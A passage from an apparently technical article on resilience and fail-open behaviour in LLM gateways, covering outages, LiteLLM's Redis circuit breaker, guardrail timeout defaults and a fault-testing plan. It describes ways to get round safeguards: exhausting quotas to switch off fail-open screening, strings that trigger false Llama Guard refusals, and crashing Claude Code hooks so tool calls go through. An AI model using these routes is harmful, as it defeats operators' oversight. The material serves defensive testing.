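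Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. The claim is plausible because the work addresses the faults that caused them, but it is the company's own judgment and is weaker evidence of protection against faults nobody has seen yet.

Most of these lessons apply to LLM gateways. A gateway's access policies, model lists and guardrail rules are also configuration, and one bad file can break every copy of the gateway. The company should therefore try configuration changes on one copy first, as it does with software updates. Engineers who use a coding agent to repair the gateway need an approved way to reach a model without going through the gateway in an emergency.

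Cloudflare's choice to let traffic through applies less well to LLM gateways, because an unscreened tool call might delete a company's files, while an extra bot visit usually does little harm to a website.

Gradual releases create another problem for a gateway, because a stolen key has to stop working everywhere at once. One solution is to send revocations immediately, in a simple format that can only remove access, and to release all other changes gradually. A faulty revocation could then lock out legitimate users, but it couldn't grant anyone access.

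### When a safety filter stops the models behind it

A Google outage on 27 February 2026 more closely resembles an LLM gateway failure. All Gemini models share a safety filtering service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change to this service caused certain requests to disrupt the filter and reduce its capacity. Customers of the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, had higher error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes, mainly in US regions and on the global endpoint.

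Switching from one Gemini model to another would have done little to help a gateway, because both models used the same filter. The gateway needed a backup at another provider, or possibly in a region the outage hadn't reached.

The error codes could also have caused a gateway to respond wrongly. Customers who pay for each request mostly received error 429, which normally means the caller has sent too many requests. Customers with reserved capacity received error 503, which means the service is unavailable. A gateway that treats every 429 as a rate limit might slow down its callers or tell a team that it had reached its limit. If many unrelated accounts suddenly get 429s from the same provider, the gateway should treat that as an outage.

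The filter appears to have failed closed, since customers got errors. But the incident report omits the share of requests that failed and whether any answers went out unfiltered.

### Why a slow service can be worse than a dead one

LiteLLM uses Redis, a fast data store, on nearly every request to check rate limits, look up cached data and track spending. In *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures*, Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief technology officer, explains what happens when Redis fails.

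If Redis stops, LiteLLM gets an error at once and reads from its main database, Postgres, instead. If Redis is only slow, it still accepts connections, but each operation can take 20 to 30 seconds to time out, and requests pile up in the meantime.

The average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the waiting time. Suppose one copy of the gateway receives 50 requests a second. If Redis answers in 5 milliseconds, an average of 0.25 requests are waiting for it. If each request waits 30 seconds, the average rises to 1,500, which may be more than the copy can hold.

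The waiting requests then time out and all query Postgres at once. Jaffer describes a system of 100 copies in which this puts 100 times the normal load on the database. A slow cache can therefore bring down the database and then the whole gateway.

LiteLLM's solution is a circuit breaker, which has been on by default since version 1.82.0. After five Redis failures in a row, the breaker opens, and LiteLLM goes straight to Postgres. After 60 seconds, LiteLLM tests Redis with one request.

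This is a good example of a degraded mode that doesn't loosen any permissions. Postgres enforces the same keys and limits, only more slowly.

The breaker counts only failures, though, so a Redis server that answers every request after 10 seconds would never open it. The first callers still wait for the full timeout. In the code Jaffer prints, each copy keeps its own count, so the copies don't all stop calling Redis at once. A timeout well under a second would reduce all these delays.

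The printed code also differs from Jaffer's description of a single test request. After that request starts, the code lets every later request through to Redis until one succeeds or fails. If Redis is still slow, each copy could build up a new queue during every test. The released software may handle this differently, so operators should test it.

Jaffer writes that Redis problems no longer cascade in production and that the extra load on Postgres is "bounded", but gives no measurements. When every breaker is open, all the checks that Redis normally handles go to Postgres. The load arrives steadily instead of in one burst, but Postgres still needs enough capacity for it.

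### What gateways do by default

Many gateways build on Envoy, an open-source proxy that can have an outside service decide whether to allow a request. Envoy's *External Authorization* lists a default limit of 200 milliseconds for the service to respond. If no response comes, Envoy rejects the request unless the operator has changed a setting, according to a copy of its reference on pkg.go.dev. kgateway and Higress, which are based on Envoy, also reject such requests by default, according to k8s-versioned-schemas' *gatewayextension v1alpha1* and Higress' *External Authentication*, respectively.

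Envoy's rate limiter has the opposite default. Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)* gives the external rate limit service 20 milliseconds to respond, and Envoy's *Rate limit* says that requests go through after an error unless the operator has chosen to refuse them. This suits an ordinary website, where a few extra requests do little harm. An LLM gateway's rate limits also control spending, so its operator may want to change the default.

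LiteLLM has more than 50 guardrail options, and their defaults for handling failed checks differ. With Gray Swan, LiteLLM waits 30 seconds for a response and then lets the request through. With Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, it waits 10 seconds and then blocks the request. LiteLLM's documentation for Vigil Guard and XecGuard also describes blocking by default. An administrator who tests one guardrail and then adds another could easily assume that both behave the same way.

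| Product and check | Default time limit | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy, authorisation | 200 ms | Refuse |
| Envoy, rate limit | 20 ms | Allow |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | 30 s | Allow |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | 10 s | Refuse |

Products also differ in what they count as a failure. LiteLLM's *generic guardrail api* describes a connector for any outside guardrail, which by default blocks requests when the guardrail fails. If an administrator sets it to fail open, it lets requests through after network errors and three error codes that mean the service is unreachable. NeuralTrust's guardrail has a broader fail-open setting, which lets a request through after any reply other than success, including replies that mean the gateway's key is invalid or its quota is used up. An expired key would then turn off screening, and an attacker with an account might turn it off by sending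 enough requests to use up the quota.

A guardrail can also fail internally while its server keeps responding. Fiddler's documentation describes separate settings for this failure and for an unreachable server. By default, LiteLLM blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler's server, but the request goes through if one of Fiddler's detectors times out. An administrator who wants to fail closed in both cases needs both settings to block requests.

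Envoy can also refuse only some requests, such as half, when its rate limiter is down. This is a reasonable way to reduce load, but it would be useless for an access check because an attacker can keep trying. With a 50% chance on each attempt, an attacker would get through at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time.

A time limit has to suit the check it applies to. TianPan.co reports that a small jailbreak detector adds about 15 to 40 milliseconds, while a guardrail based on a large language model can have long delays under load. Envoy's 200-millisecond limit would be enough for the small detector but might often cut off the model-based guardrail. With a fail-open setting, the gateway would let a prompt through unscreened each time that happened.

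An outage can also look like a refusal. When Higress can't reach the authorisation service, it returns error 403 by default, the same code that Envoy uses for a caller without permission. The operator can choose a different code. Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)* describes how the authorisation service can report an internal error separately from a denial.

A company's configuration may differ from the product's default. For example, a DigitalOcean tutorial includes sample Envoy settings that make authorisation fail open, and readers may copy them. Bugs can also change the behaviour. Tetrate's release notes list a fixed Envoy Gateway bug in which setting one type of extension to fail open removed another type altogether. If a guardrail ran in the second type, the company could have lost it by changing an unrelated setting.

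Operators who choose to fail open can still track when it happens. Envoy counts the requests it lets through after an authorisation error. Higress can add a header to each such request, and a tool connector could use that header to refuse unchecked tool calls.

### Failures that an attacker can cause

An attacker may be able to trigger any of these failures, sometimes without an outage. For example, short strings made Llama Guard 3 refuse legitimate requests. According to TianPan.co, the strings contain nothing harmful and can also spread through a tampered client configuration. Other guardrail models may react differently.

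Such an attack may be hard to notice because guardrails already make mistakes. According to TianPan.co, widely used moderation systems wrongly block from under 1% to over 25% of harmless text, depending on the test. A company should therefore track the share of blocked requests separately for each application and prompt template. A sudden rise for one template suggests that someone has changed it. A rise across all of them could come from a new version of the guardrail, which an outside supplier may install without warning.

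The Gemini outage also suggests that an attacker might be able to disable a company's guardrail by finding a request that disrupts it, without flooding it with traffic. Google attributed the outage to a configuration change and didn't mention an attack, but certain requests were enough to disrupt the filter.

Checks on a developer's own machine can fail open too. Claude Code doesn't stop a tool call when the hook inspecting it crashes or times out. Blake Crosley explains that a hook blocks a call only if it returns exit code 2 or an explicit refusal. Most programs return a different code when they crash, so Claude Code treats the crash as a harmless error. An attacker who controls the text of a command might be able to break the hook by making the command long or strange enough.

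A small wrapper around the hook can prevent most of this by running the real check with a time limit shorter than Claude Code's and returning exit code 2 unless the check clearly approves the command. A mistyped path can still keep the wrapper from running, so the developer should try a forbidden but harmless command at the start of a session.

### How to test failure modes

Turning a component off tests only the simplest kind of failure. Google's bad policy had blank fields, Cloudflare's old proxy returned wrong scores, and LiteLLM's Redis problem was a delay. A useful set of tests would cover all of these.

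| Fault to create | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Stop the component or block its network | The gateway enters the planned degraded mode and alerts staff |
| Slow answers | Delay replies to just under the timeout, then well over it | Queues stay short and the database doesn't overload |
| Error codes | Return 401, 403, 429 and 503 | None of them turns off a required check |
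| Malformed data | Send empty or cut-off replies, blank policy fields and oversized files | The gateway doesn't crash and keeps its last valid policy |
| Wrong answers | Return the same score for every prompt | Prompts with known answers reveal the fault |
| Intermittent failure | Alternate between good and bad replies every few minutes | The gateway doesn't return to normal too early |
| Mass restart | Restart every copy at once | The copies spread out their retries |

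Envoy Gateway's *Gateway API Extensions* lists a built-in fault filter, which can delay requests or answer them with errors. Testers need a stand-in service that returns whatever they choose to simulate malformed data and wrong scores. Using a stand-in for the model also saves money, and it should return some tool calls so testers can check whether the text-only mode removes them.

Each test has to check whether the gateway still enforces permissions, as well as whether it still responds. A gateway that keeps answering during a fault may look healthy on a dashboard while it accepts revoked tokens. Suppose testers prepare 100 requests. Half are legitimate, and the rest include requests with revoked tokens, prompts the guardrail should block, forbidden tool calls and requests from teams with no budget left. The testers first send all 100 with every component working and record which ones the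 gateway allows. They then send the same requests under each fault. If the gateway allows any request it refused in the first run, it has broken the rule that degraded mode must never permit what normal mode forbids.

The testers should also check where each request ends up. Envoy warns that a step after authorisation can make the proxy choose a new route, so a request may reach a destination with different rules. An LLM gateway that chooses a fallback model after its access check could have the same problem.

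Testing seven faults on each of the six components in the worked design takes at most 42 tests. Testing faults in two components at once adds up to 735 more, so a company may want to start with pairs that share a server or cloud region, or that an attacker could disable together. It should run the tests on a copy of the gateway first and repeat them after upgrades, since an upgrade can change a default.

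Public evidence from LLM gateways themselves is still limited. Jaffer's account has no figures for load or downtime before and after the circuit breaker. LiteLLM's guardrail pages give default settings, but not how often guardrails time out or how many unscreened prompts then reach a model. An operator could provide much of this missing evidence by publishing fault-test results, along with the gateway's version and settings, including every request the gateway should have refused but allowed.
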